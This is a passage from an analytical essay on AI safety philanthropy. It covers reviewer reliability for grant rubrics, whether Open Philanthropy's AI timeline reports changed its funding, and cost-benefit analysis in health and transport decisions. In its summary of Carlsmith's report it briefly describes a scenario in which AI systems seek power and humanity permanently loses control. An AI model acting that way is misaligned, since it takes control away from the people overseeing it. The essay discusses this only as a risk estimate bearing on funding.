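- campaign: 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × (4 + 5 + 2) = 3.0

If the path to lower risk counts for 40% and track record for 20%, the test team gets 3.2 and the campaign gets 3.4. The ranking reverses although no judge has changed a score. The two projects tie when track record counts for 24% and the path to lower risk for 36%.

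A funder could therefore use the weights to justify a choice it had already made, unless it fixed them before reading the applications. But anyone who saw the weights could dispute them. Green-Lowe, for example, thinks the foundation Ability Central is mistaken to give applicants five times as many points for having people with disabilities among their leaders as for a clear assessment of need. He can criticize this weighting only because the foundation wrote it down.

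Written reasons for departures would also make the rubric's influence easier to judge. If staff overruled it in two cases out of 100, it would probably be guiding their decisions, whereas 40 would suggest it was closer to a formality. But a low count would still be ambiguous, because staff who already knew which project they wanted could choose scores that made overruling unnecessary.

Green-Lowe thinks large funders could easily afford formal scoring criteria. He put Open Philanthropy's giving to AI governance alone at over $100 million a year, and a typical foundation's overhead at 11% to 15% of its giving. One twentieth of that overhead would provide about $600,000 a year for designing and explaining rubrics. That figure excludes the judges' time, which would probably cost more.

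### Gaming, existing practice and false precision

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that applicants would game explicit targets. An advocacy group that earned points for meetings with Congress might arrange hundreds of useless ones with junior staff. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being good when people are rewarded for scoring well on it.

Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding factors until gaming the score was harder than doing the work. Restaurants know what food inspectors check, but they still have to wash the dishes to pass. He thought few applicants would find it worthwhile to game a five-page rubric for a $1 million grant, especially if staff could overrule the total. This argument is convincing for restaurants and homeless shelters, where a clean kitchen or a bed is much of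 what the inspector wants. But a good meeting with a legislator's adviser is valuable only if it eventually helps prevent a catastrophe, and adding factors doesn't make that link easier to observe.

When Green-Lowe asked the LTFF manager about formal criteria, the manager doubted that any functional fund in the world had "formalized grantmaking criteria" and added that the LTFF deliberately included people with different principles. Green-Lowe pointed to several foundations that publish scoring rubrics, and suggested that managers who disagree could each publish their own. His examples refute the manager's claim if it means that no serious fund uses such criteria, but they don't show that funds with rubrics choose better grants. The LTFF has since decided to close and, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, will leave about $0.9 million to a new AI safety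 fund, which could adopt written criteria from the start.

A more serious objection is that a rubric may only record an impression as a number. Green-Lowe makes this complaint about the LTFF's scores. He thinks a detailed rubric is different because a judge who wanted to inflate a score would have to lie about whether the project met a written standard, and most people who work for nonprofits would hate to do that. But a judge can inflate a score without lying. She could raise the test team's 2 for its path to lower risk to a 3 by counting a company's friendly email as a partial commitment. Research funders have tested on a large scale how much a written standard limits this freedom.

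### How far reviewers agree

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, already has about three scientists score each application against written criteria. They rate its significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). They also score its overall impact, which is a separate judgment rather than a weighted sum of the other scores.

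For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications under NIH's procedures. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on who reviewed the application than on what it proposed. Pier told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. This is a problem for Green-Lowe's answer about lying, because honest reviewers with the same instructions can still use the scale differently.

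But NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that agreement between reviewers looks much lower when a sample contains only good proposals, because the differences between them are small. They analysed scores for 72 applications to one biomedical programme and 2,076 to NIH, covering the full range of quality. In both, they estimated that reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, was above 0.6.

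Using more reviewers helps because their individual errors partly cancel. If one reviewer's score has reliability r, the average of n independent reviewers has reliability

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviews per proposal. For overall impact, the average of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for a single reviewer. They would have needed 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. The sample had a restricted range because all 48 projects eventually got funding, although half of the proposals were earlier versions that NIH had turned down.

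The largest comparison comes from Norway. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four funders. The reliability of a single review was 0.18 to 0.29, and that of an application's average score, usually based on three to five reviews, was 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Reviewers' general tendencies explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a few erratic reviewers wouldn't have helped much. The researchers expected clearer criteria and more structured forms to help only a little.

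*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, reports very high agreement among the experts who assess proposals for a European Union fellowship scheme, both before and after the experts discuss the proposals. The proposals generally got high scores, which may explain part of the agreement.

Discussion among reviewers can make their agreement look better than it is. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement in NIH-style mock panels on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05. Members had persuaded each other, and a different panel would have settled on different scores. A fund that wants independent opinions from its judges should therefore collect their scores before they talk.

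### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers could disagree and still produce an average that identifies the best projects. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this in 2015 using the review scores of 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, produced on average 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. These differences remained after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's publication record, past grants and institution, so reviewers seemed to learn something from the proposal that they couldn't have got from a CV.

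In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Fang, Bowen and Casadevall objected that the sample included many applications too weak to win funding today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20% and found that scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity within that group. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have selected 58% of the more cited half, compared with 50% in a lottery. Even among grants with the best possible score, 17% led to no citations.

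The two findings are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations, which is easy to detect across 137,000 grants but helps very little in choosing between two grants. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that reviewers can pick out the top 2% and the weak applications but can't rank those in between. It also mentions that famous scientists may attract both good scores and citations, which would make reviewers look better at spotting the top 2% than they are.

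Both analyses also have a weakness that Lindner and Nakamura had already identified in this kind of study in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015). When NIH funds applications with poor scores, it selects particular ones as exceptions rather than choosing at random. It also negotiates changes with applicants after the review, so the project that produced the citations may differ from the one the reviewers scored.

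### Scoring without an outcome to check

None of these studies compares reviewers who used a rubric with reviewers who didn't, so they can't show that informal judgment is better. AI safety grantmakers who decide by general impression might agree even less than NIH's reviewers do. But given these studies, written criteria and three judges are unlikely to give an AI safety fund a precise ranking. In the example, the campaign led by 0.2 points under the second set of weights. If one of the three judges had scored the test team's path to lower risk two points higher, the team would have won by slightly less than 0.1 points.

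A rubric would probably be more useful for screening out weak proposals than for choosing among the best ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about 81% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding but only about a third of the time on the top ones, and expertise made almost no difference.

NIH can check its scores against citations, though citations are a poor measure. An AI safety fund can't measure the risk it has averted, so it might judge its rubric by whether its reviewers agree. The most reliable criterion in Forscher and colleagues' data was the investigator, perhaps because reviewers could count past grants and publications. The researchers warned that such counts are reliable but not necessarily valid. A fund that revised its rubric to increase agreement could therefore come to favour applicants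 with long CVs, which would put established researchers ahead of new organisations, and probably ahead of advocates like Green-Lowe.

His argument that written criteria expose a funder's reasons doesn't depend on precise scores. If three judges give the test team's path to lower risk a 1, a 2 and a 3 and cite their evidence, a reader can see that they disagree about whether companies will adopt the tests. An overall score of 3.2 wouldn't show this disagreement. The research offers less support for his claim that rubrics would lead to grants that do more good, because that depends on whether the criteria and weights are right.

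When scores can't distinguish between good proposals, Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH identify the top 20% and choose among them at random or according to its programme priorities. Green-Lowe similarly argues that if estimates are too rough to distinguish between individual projects, grantmakers may as well fund every plausible project in the most effective category. He is confident that this category is advocacy, but choosing it requires the same kind of estimate that he says grantmakers may be unable to make.

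## Whether AI timeline and takeoff reports changed funding levels

A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive can inform how much a funder spends this year and which kinds of work it looks for, before it uses rubrics and scores to choose between proposals. Between 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy's researchers published three long reports with numerical estimates of when such AI would arrive, how dangerous it would be and how fast the change would come. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since raised its AI safety giving to over $1 billion a year. People who worked there or received its funding have argued publicly about how much the reports influenced its decisions.

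### What the three reports estimated

The first was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and how much the biggest buyer could afford in each future year. In her model, transformative AI becomes likely once the biggest buyer can afford enough computation to train it.

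Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Time for better methods to halve this | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person's learning from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 3 years | 20% |
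| Genome | The network has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback takes months or years | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have ever done | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10% |

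She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of the six was right.

A simplified calculation with inputs close to Cotra's shows how a compute requirement becomes a date. In it, a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and that number doubles every 2.5 years. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that budget doubles every two years. The largest run in 2025 therefore uses about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. By then the short-horizon requirement has fallen to about 3 × 10³⁰, roughly 8,000 times more than that run uses. Cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better methods together halve the gap roughly every ten months, so it closes around 2035, or around 2042 on the medium-horizon anchor. If the short-horizon requirement were 100 times lower, the gap would close around 2030. Cotra combined all the anchors and got a median of about 2050.

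Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimated the danger by 2070. Carlsmith split it into six conditions and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held:

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its own situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
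| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Doubling only the two 40% figures would raise the result from about 5% to about 21%.

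Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimated the length of AI takeoff, measured as the time between AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. Like Cotra, Davidson compared the computation needed with the computation people could afford, but he let AI speed up the research that improves both. In the simplest case, if AI does half of the research tasks, people can put all their time into the other half and finish twice as fast. If it does 80%, they finish five times as fast. Progress therefore accelerates before AI can do every task. Davidson's median estimate for takeoff was about three years.

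Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson later became more alarmed. In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and Carlsmith raised his estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 from 5% to over 10%. In 2025 Davidson and a co-author thought it about 60% likely that, once AI does all AI research, more than three years of normal AI progress would happen in less than one.

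These revisions are some evidence against the charge that Open Philanthropy wanted reports that would justify spending more on AI safety. Short timelines and high risks would have best supported more spending, but the first versions gave longer timelines and lower risks than the same researchers later believed. However, the revisions all followed the same burst of AI progress, so they aren't independent evidence. The researchers may also have toned down their original conclusions to seem respectable.

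### What Open Philanthropy said the reports were for

In October 2024 Open Philanthropy listed all three among its staff's main writings on AI, but said that they did not represent its institutional view because "no such view exists". It explained that its staff and grantees often disagreed. This disclaimer was about the organisation's beliefs, and is little evidence of how anyone there used the reports. Cotra had said that she began her report partly because the answer could affect budgets. But neither she nor the organisation said what budget would follow from a median of 2050, or how a median of 2035 would change it.

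The organisation also had more than one forecast to choose from. Davidson's 2021 estimate, based on how long other ambitious technologies took to develop, pointed to a later date than Cotra's, and his takeoff report pointed to an earlier one. A manager who wanted support for a budget could have found it in one of these forecasts.

The decision to make AI a priority came before all three reports. Karnofsky (2016) listed AI risk among the issues in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*. He said that without his forecast earlier that year of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority. His claim covers the level of effort as well as the choice of cause, and he made it in advance. It is the clearest statement by a senior figure that a timeline forecast guided Open Philanthropy's AI work, but the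 forecast was a short argument in a blog post, published four years before Cotra's model.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received grants from Open Philanthropy. In December 2025 he wrote, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had expected powerful AI too late and underestimated the chance that it would destroy humanity, and that these mistaken beliefs had controlled funding. He gave Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports as examples. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the reports were representative, and that a worldview of this kind would decide whether MIRI got money. He asked Open Philanthropy staff and others to correct him if he had the organisation's history wrong.

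He set a demanding test for contrary evidence. It had to show that, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, someone who expected AI in less than 30 years or put the chance of ruin above 10% had the power to direct large sums, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He excluded internal debate, forum posts by its employees, and an admission that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared such an admission to an expensively dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink within a week.

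Yudkowsky also criticised the reports themselves. He called Carlsmith's report a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", his name for splitting an event into many steps and giving each a moderate probability, which makes the product small whatever the truth. When Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had worked at Oxford, defended the reports as honest attempts to reason in public, Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were earnest. But he thought they had underestimated how hard it is to keep one's beliefs from drifting towards what pleases funders and friends, and he called the resulting beliefs "ultimately self-serving". On this account, the staff could have rationalized without knowing it.

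His evidence about funding is thin. He doesn't name the staff who spoke to him or say when they did, and he has a stake in the answer as a founder of an organisation that wanted more money. The first report also appeared too late to have affected the MIRI grants of 2016, 2017 and 2019, and Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for keeping the 2016 grant small didn't include a forecast. Staff could have held the same beliefs before anyone wrote them up, but then the reports would only have recorded beliefs that were already influencing funding.

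### The replies from people who were there

Yudkowsky also posted his challenge, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, on the forum LessWrong, where people with more direct knowledge of the funding replied. One of them, probably the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, had worked at a Berkeley research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. He conceded that, if one had to assign beliefs to the whole organisation in about 2020, a median timeline of 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin would be a reasonable summary. But he didn't think these beliefs had made much difference to its grants for technical research. He argued that people nearly always want to act as though AI will come soon and be dangerous, whatever their median, because they have more influence in those cases.

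In an invented example, a fast project does 10 units of good if transformative AI arrives within ten years and none otherwise. A slow project costs the same and does 2 units of good if transformative AI arrives later and none otherwise.

| Chance that AI arrives within ten years | Expected value of the fast project | Expected value of the slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
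| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The fast project is the better choice if the chance is above one in six. A funder that raised its estimate from 20% to 50% would still prefer the same project, which is Shah's point. But the project would be two and a half times as valuable at 50%, so a funder with a bar of 3 units would reject it at 20% and accept it at 50%. Shah's argument is about choosing between technical projects, so forecasts could still affect how much a funder spends on them. It also depends on the judgment that people can do more good if AI comes soon, when they might do less because they would have less time.

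A similar reply apparently came from Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, one of Coefficient's largest grantees. He wrote that many staff had expected AI within 30 years and put the risk above 10%, and that most of those working on AI grants thought an AI takeover more likely than Carlsmith did. His impression was that most AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's figures. He thought the grants would have been hugely different if staff had chosen them solely on the assumption that AI was over 30 years away and the risk under 10%.

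That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because a median of 30 years still leaves a substantial chance of AI within ten. Even a firm believer in Cotra's report wouldn't have planned only for distant AI. To learn whether the report mattered, one would have to ask what Open Philanthropy would have done if the report's median had been ten years.

Karnofsky's reply in the LessWrong thread comes closest to answering this. He confirmed that in November 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at no less than 10% by 2036, and said he could have sympathised with someone who put the 2036 figure at 40% or 50%. He now thinks it more likely than not by 2031 or so, and accepts that people may fairly call his old timelines bad. But he doubts that a bad forecast means bad decisions, and compared himself with a trader who needs to know whether to buy or sell a stock but not the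 exact distribution of its future price. He said that between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time asking what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years, and checking that it was doing those things.

He also described what people with shorter timelines had wanted from him. Many would have given more to alignment research and less to policy. Some would have treated the amount of money going out as a number to maximise. He thought that following them would often have been worse, and didn't wish he had pushed more money out even if AI was now a year away. So he denies that a shorter forecast should have raised spending much. But his account also implies that people with different timelines would have divided the money differently between policy and research, which is harder to square with the view that timelines made little difference. (The disagreement may have come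 from their other beliefs about what works, as he seems to think.)

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Yudkowsky had posted the same text, several replies discussed Oxford. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that his colleague Toby Ord's median AI timeline was about 15 years in 2017. Ord reported a record of a forecasting exercise from that year, in which eight people at or around an Oxford research institute drew their probability distributions without seeing each other's. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034. This record is stronger evidence than a recollection, and it counts against the claim about Oxford, but none of these people controlled Open Philanthropy's budget. MacAskill added his impression that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

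Others questioned whether Cotra had been wrong. The commenter titotal pointed out that neither powerful AI nor a catastrophe has happened, so nobody knows yet which forecasts were bad. Matthew Barnett, who expects transformative AI in about 2045, noted that her definition of it was strict. Cotra predicted a $1 billion training run in 2025. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, expected the largest run to cost only $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. A funder that replaced conventional opinion like theirs with her median would have become more worried.

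Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied. He thought ChatGPT, rather than Open Philanthropy, had got people to take AI risk seriously, and that afterwards the funder's opinions did more harm than good. He suspected that its moderate beliefs distorted the research it paid for, partly because of whom it chose to fund and partly because researchers knew "where their bread is buttered". But Shah remembered that when he asked someone from Open Philanthropy for an opinion, they wouldn't give one, because they didn't want grantees to adapt their views to the funder's.

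Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected AI much sooner than Cotra did, changed each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought was right and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on the inputs one likes, and why Kokotajlo wouldn't admit that his intuition came first. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to fit models to their opinions, but he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions. If he is right, the spreadsheet changed the views of someone who disagreed with its inputs, which is what Weiss called conceptual use.

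Almost everything either side says about decisions is recollection from years later, and the dated documents record beliefs rather than decisions. For example, in a comment preserved in the LessWrong thread, Karnofsky said in August 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. This contradicts the idea that everyone in charge before ChatGPT thought the risk was under 10%. But nobody in the thread produced a budget, a grant file or a memo that cites one of the three reports, and nobody named a grant that would have been decided differently with a different median.

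### The yearly totals

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its published totals start in 2024, so the table lists individual grants to give a sense of scale for earlier years.

| Year | Forecasts and other events | AI safety giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy begins to support work on AI risk | – |
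| 2016 | Karnofsky puts transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more | $500,000 to MIRI |
| 2017 | Some leading AI safety researchers argue for five-year timelines | $30M to OpenAI, $3.75M to MIRI |
| 2018 | | – |
| 2019 | | $2.65M to MIRI |
| 2020 | Cotra's report | – |
| 2021 | Carlsmith's report | – |
| 2022 | Cotra and Carlsmith revise their figures; FTX collapses; OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – |
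| 2023 | Davidson's report; Open Philanthropy raises its longtermist bar | – |
| 2024 | | $168M |
| 2025 | | $351M |
| 2026 | | over $1B expected |

The totals begin four years after Cotra's report, so they can't show whether spending rose soon after it. Most of the growth they record came late.

Other published totals differ because they count different things. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) gives about $50 million for 2024, but that figure covers only technical research projects. 80,000 Hours' figure of over $400 million for 2025 probably includes AI policy grants that the $351 million leaves out. Commitments also count several years' money at once. 80,000 Hours puts global AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million, although Open Philanthropy's two 2017 grants in the table total almost $34 million. This is probably partly because 80,000 Hours spread such grants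 over several years or left out the one to OpenAI.

The reports' publication dates are also an imprecise guide to when they could have started to influence funding. Davidson published his in early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. But someone who had helped to build the model wrote in the LessWrong thread that its basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. Senior staff could therefore have acted on the argument a year before publication. FTX's collapse, ChatGPT's release and the report's publication also fell within about three months of each other, so their effects would be hard to separate even with monthly grant data from before and after the report.

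### Why giving grew

Coefficient's president, Emily Oehlsen, who took over its AI work in March 2025, probably wrote the announcement of the 2026 total. She said that Coefficient was speeding up its giving because her timelines had become shorter, mainly due to rapid progress in AI capabilities, AI that can program by itself, AI companies' growing revenue and her own daily use of AI. She didn't mention any of the three reports. She also thought that most of Coefficient's work was worth doing even if advanced AI takes a long time to arrive, which suggests that her forecast affected the pace of giving more than the choice of projects.

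This is direct testimony that beliefs about timelines raised spending, and that events rather than an explicit model changed those beliefs. The reports could still have had an indirect effect, because someone who had read Davidson in 2023 might have seen sooner why a program that writes code could bring transformative AI closer. But an investor who had never heard of him could have drawn the same conclusion from the revenue figures.

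A year and a half earlier, in March 2025, Berger had written that a central open question was whether to advise Good Ventures, Coefficient's main funder, to spend "significantly faster" because transformative AI seemed closer. The answer would depend largely on whether Coefficient could find enough cost-effective work to fund.

On the assumptions in Karnofsky's 2023 budget, a foundation whose capital would last about 50 years would run out in a little over 12 if it doubled its spending. Doubling would be reckless if the foundation expected the important opportunities to be spread over half a century, but sensible if it expected most of them within a decade. A timeline report could therefore guide the decision, though Coefficient hasn't said that it did such a calculation for the increase in 2026.

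An increase in the donors' wealth could also explain much of the growth. Meta's share price fell to about $90 in November 2022, and by the end of 2024 it was more than six times as high. Moskovitz and Tuna had also long intended to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. Tuna said in an interview with Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that they were approaching the rate of giving this would require, and Berger had said much the same in his March 2025 letter. If they were already close to that rate in March 2025, the plan alone can't explain why total giving was on course to double between 2025 and 2026. They must have become richer, found other donors or decided to spend sooner.

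Coefficient's giving outside AI rose too. A forecast about AI gives little reason to donate more to global health charities, so something was increasing the whole budget. Coefficient directed $87 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2024. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient has now promised more than ten times as much, though GiveWell may not spend it all this year.

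By a rough calculation, that increase in total giving explains about two fifths of the projected rise in AI safety funding from 2024 to 2026, and a shift towards AI explains the rest. Berger reported that total giving grew by over 50% in 2025 to just over $1 billion, which implies around $670 million in 2024. About 25% of that, or $170 million, went to AI safety. If Coefficient gives $2 billion in 2026 and half goes to AI safety, AI safety funding will have risen by about $830 million. At a constant 25% share, it would have risen by about $330 million, to $500 million. The shift is probably smaller than this, because the $1 billion for AI is best read as an upper estimate. But AI safety's share had already risen to about 35% in 2025, and neither a high share price nor a plan to spend everything explains why it should get a larger share.

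**Other donors.** Coefficient's funding from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna has also grown. It was roughly $100 million in 2024, about 15% of what Coefficient raised or directed that year, and over $200 million in 2025, by Tuna's account. The increase is probably less than a third of the growth in Coefficient's total giving between those years.

The prospect of new donors may affect funding levels more than timeline and takeoff reports do. Coefficient expects new money and wants organisations to be ready to use it. They need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today may do more than a dollar in two years. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, interviewed Berger, who expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. TNW notes that he presents this figure as the output of a model, which assumes that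 OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. An explicit forecast may therefore be guiding AI safety spending, but it is a forecast of donations rather than of AI progress. Someone could test its influence by asking what Coefficient would have committed in 2026 if both companies had postponed their listings indefinitely.

The same expectation could also be a reason to spend less. If other donors will soon have far more money than the field can use, a funder might prefer to leave the ordinary grants to them and save its own money for work they won't support. Coefficient evidently thinks preparing the field is more urgent, and it may be right, but the forecast alone doesn't show that.

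The collapse of FTX, and the pause in new commitments that followed, probably made the later growth in funding look steeper. Some of the increase after 2023 may therefore be recovery from an unusually cautious year, but this can't explain much of the jump from $351 million to over $1 billion.

Berger explained the low spending of 2024 with little reference to forecasts. He wrote that Coefficient had spent too slowly on technical research because it struggled to hire qualified senior people and because earlier grants had been disappointing. It had also been too slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more productive by letting researchers test, on real systems, ideas they could previously only argue about. On this account, reading timeline reports in 2023 would not have given Coefficient the staff it needed to approve more grants.

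Coefficient says staff time is still the main limit on what it can achieve. Muehlhauser estimates that a new grantmaker moves $30 million a year. At that pace, the rise in funding since 2024 would have required nearly 30 more people. Coefficient avoided some of that hiring by approving grants faster and making much larger ones. As of September 2026, most of the grants over $20 million that it had ever made against global catastrophic risks were from that year. Shorter timelines gave it a reason to make these changes, but a funder with more money and too few staff would have had good reason to make them anyway.

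Coefficient's biosecurity giving has grown at a similar rate to its AI safety giving. It rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026, about five times the 2024 figure, while AI safety is on course for a sixfold rise. The two programmes share a leader, donors and a faster approval process, which could explain the similarity. But expectations about AI may also have raised biosecurity funding, because someone who expects powerful AI soon may also expect it to help people make biological weapons.

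### Effects on what Coefficient funds

There is better evidence that beliefs about timelines changed the kind of work Coefficient supports. In 2024 Cotra stopped managing technical safety grants so that she could track AI capabilities and plan for transformative AI within a few years. In 2025 Claire Zabel, another senior grantmaker, started a team to work out what Coefficient should do if transformative AI arrives that soon. Coefficient's other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge between earlier and later dates. A funder sure that transformative AI was 30 years away would have had little reason to set up Zabel's team.

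If all of the technical team's grants ($46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025) fall within the totals above, technical research's share of the money rose from 27% to 45%, while giving to the rest of the portfolio rose by only about 60%. This shift fits Karnofsky's remark that people with short timelines tended to want more alignment research relative to policy, but Berger attributed it to a new team and to research that had become more productive. Either change could have produced the shift even if everyone at Coefficient still expected transformative AI in 2050.

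## What studies of other institutions found about cost-benefit analysis

The argument about Open Philanthropy's forecasts relies on people's memories because outsiders have no list of the options it considered and the numbers for each. Some governments publish such lists. Their officials have for decades used cost-benefit analysis, which compares the value of a project's benefits with its costs, and researchers have tested whether the results predict which projects officials choose. The results predict decisions well in English health care but hardly at all for Norwegian road projects.

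### Drugs in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the National Health Service should provide in England and Wales. It measures value by the extra cost of each quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health or the equivalent. A drug that costs £12,000 more than the existing treatment and adds 0.4 QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY. Below £20,000 per QALY, NICE normally relies on the cost-effectiveness estimate. Above that, its committees also consider listed factors such as how certain the estimate is and whether the drug extends the lives of dying patients. Above £30,000, they need an increasingly strong case for recommending the treatment.

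In *Does NICE have a cost effectiveness threshold*, Devlin and Parkin (2003) presented an early test of whether NICE follows this policy. They found 51 yes-or-no decisions made by May 2002, but only 33 had the data they needed, and seven of those were rejections. Cost per QALY alone wasn't a statistically significant predictor of the decisions, and it correctly predicted only two of the seven rejections. It became significant once they accounted for the uncertainty of each estimate and the number of people with the disease. With so few rejections, one or two unusual cases could have changed the result.

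A decade later there was much more data. Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2014), in *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions*, collected all 763 decisions that NICE had published by the end of 2011, each about one treatment for one group of patients. About 428 had a usable cost per QALY:

| Cost per QALY | Decisions | Share that NICE approved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £20,000 | 182 | 92% |
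| £20,000 to £30,000 | 61 | 82% |
| Over £30,000 | 184 | 38% |

Cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82% of these decisions, but always guessing "yes" would have been right 67% of the time, because NICE approved two thirds of the treatments. The prediction was right for 93% of approvals but only 59% of rejections. Without cost per QALY, the other factors the researchers measured correctly predicted 73% of decisions.

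In their most accurate model, a treatment had a 25% chance of rejection at £27,000 per QALY, 50% at £40,000 and 75% at £52,000. NICE was therefore more generous in practice than its stated range suggests. It was also more generous to some patients. In one version of the model, the odds of approval were about three times as high for cancer treatments as for treatments of less common types of disease with the same cost and other measured features. For another 161 decisions, NICE relied on clinical grounds or a lack of clinical evidence and didn't consider cost-effectiveness. (Drug companies, which would like to know how NICE decides, paid for the study.)

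### Roads and railways in Sweden and Norway

Sweden's national transport plan for 2010 to 2021 allows a more revealing comparison, because politicians and civil servants chose from the same list of projects. Eliasson and Lundberg (2010) studied the plan in *Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?* Planners had full cost-benefit analyses for 479 road and rail projects. The government first reserved places for 90 of them, and the road and rail administrations and the regions then chose about 150 more for the main plan.

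The Swedish measure of return is a project's benefits minus its costs, divided by the investment. A road that costs 100 million kronor and produces benefits worth 150 million has a return of 0.5, and anything below zero does more harm than good. The paper's rounded percentages imply roughly these choices:

| Calculated return | Share of all projects that the government chose | Share of the remaining projects that planners chose |
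|---|---|---|
| Below −0.5 | 11% | 20% |
| −0.5 to 0 | 22% | 23% |
| 0 to 1 | 19% | 47% |
| 1 to 2 | 28% | 53% |
| Above 2 | 17% | 73% |

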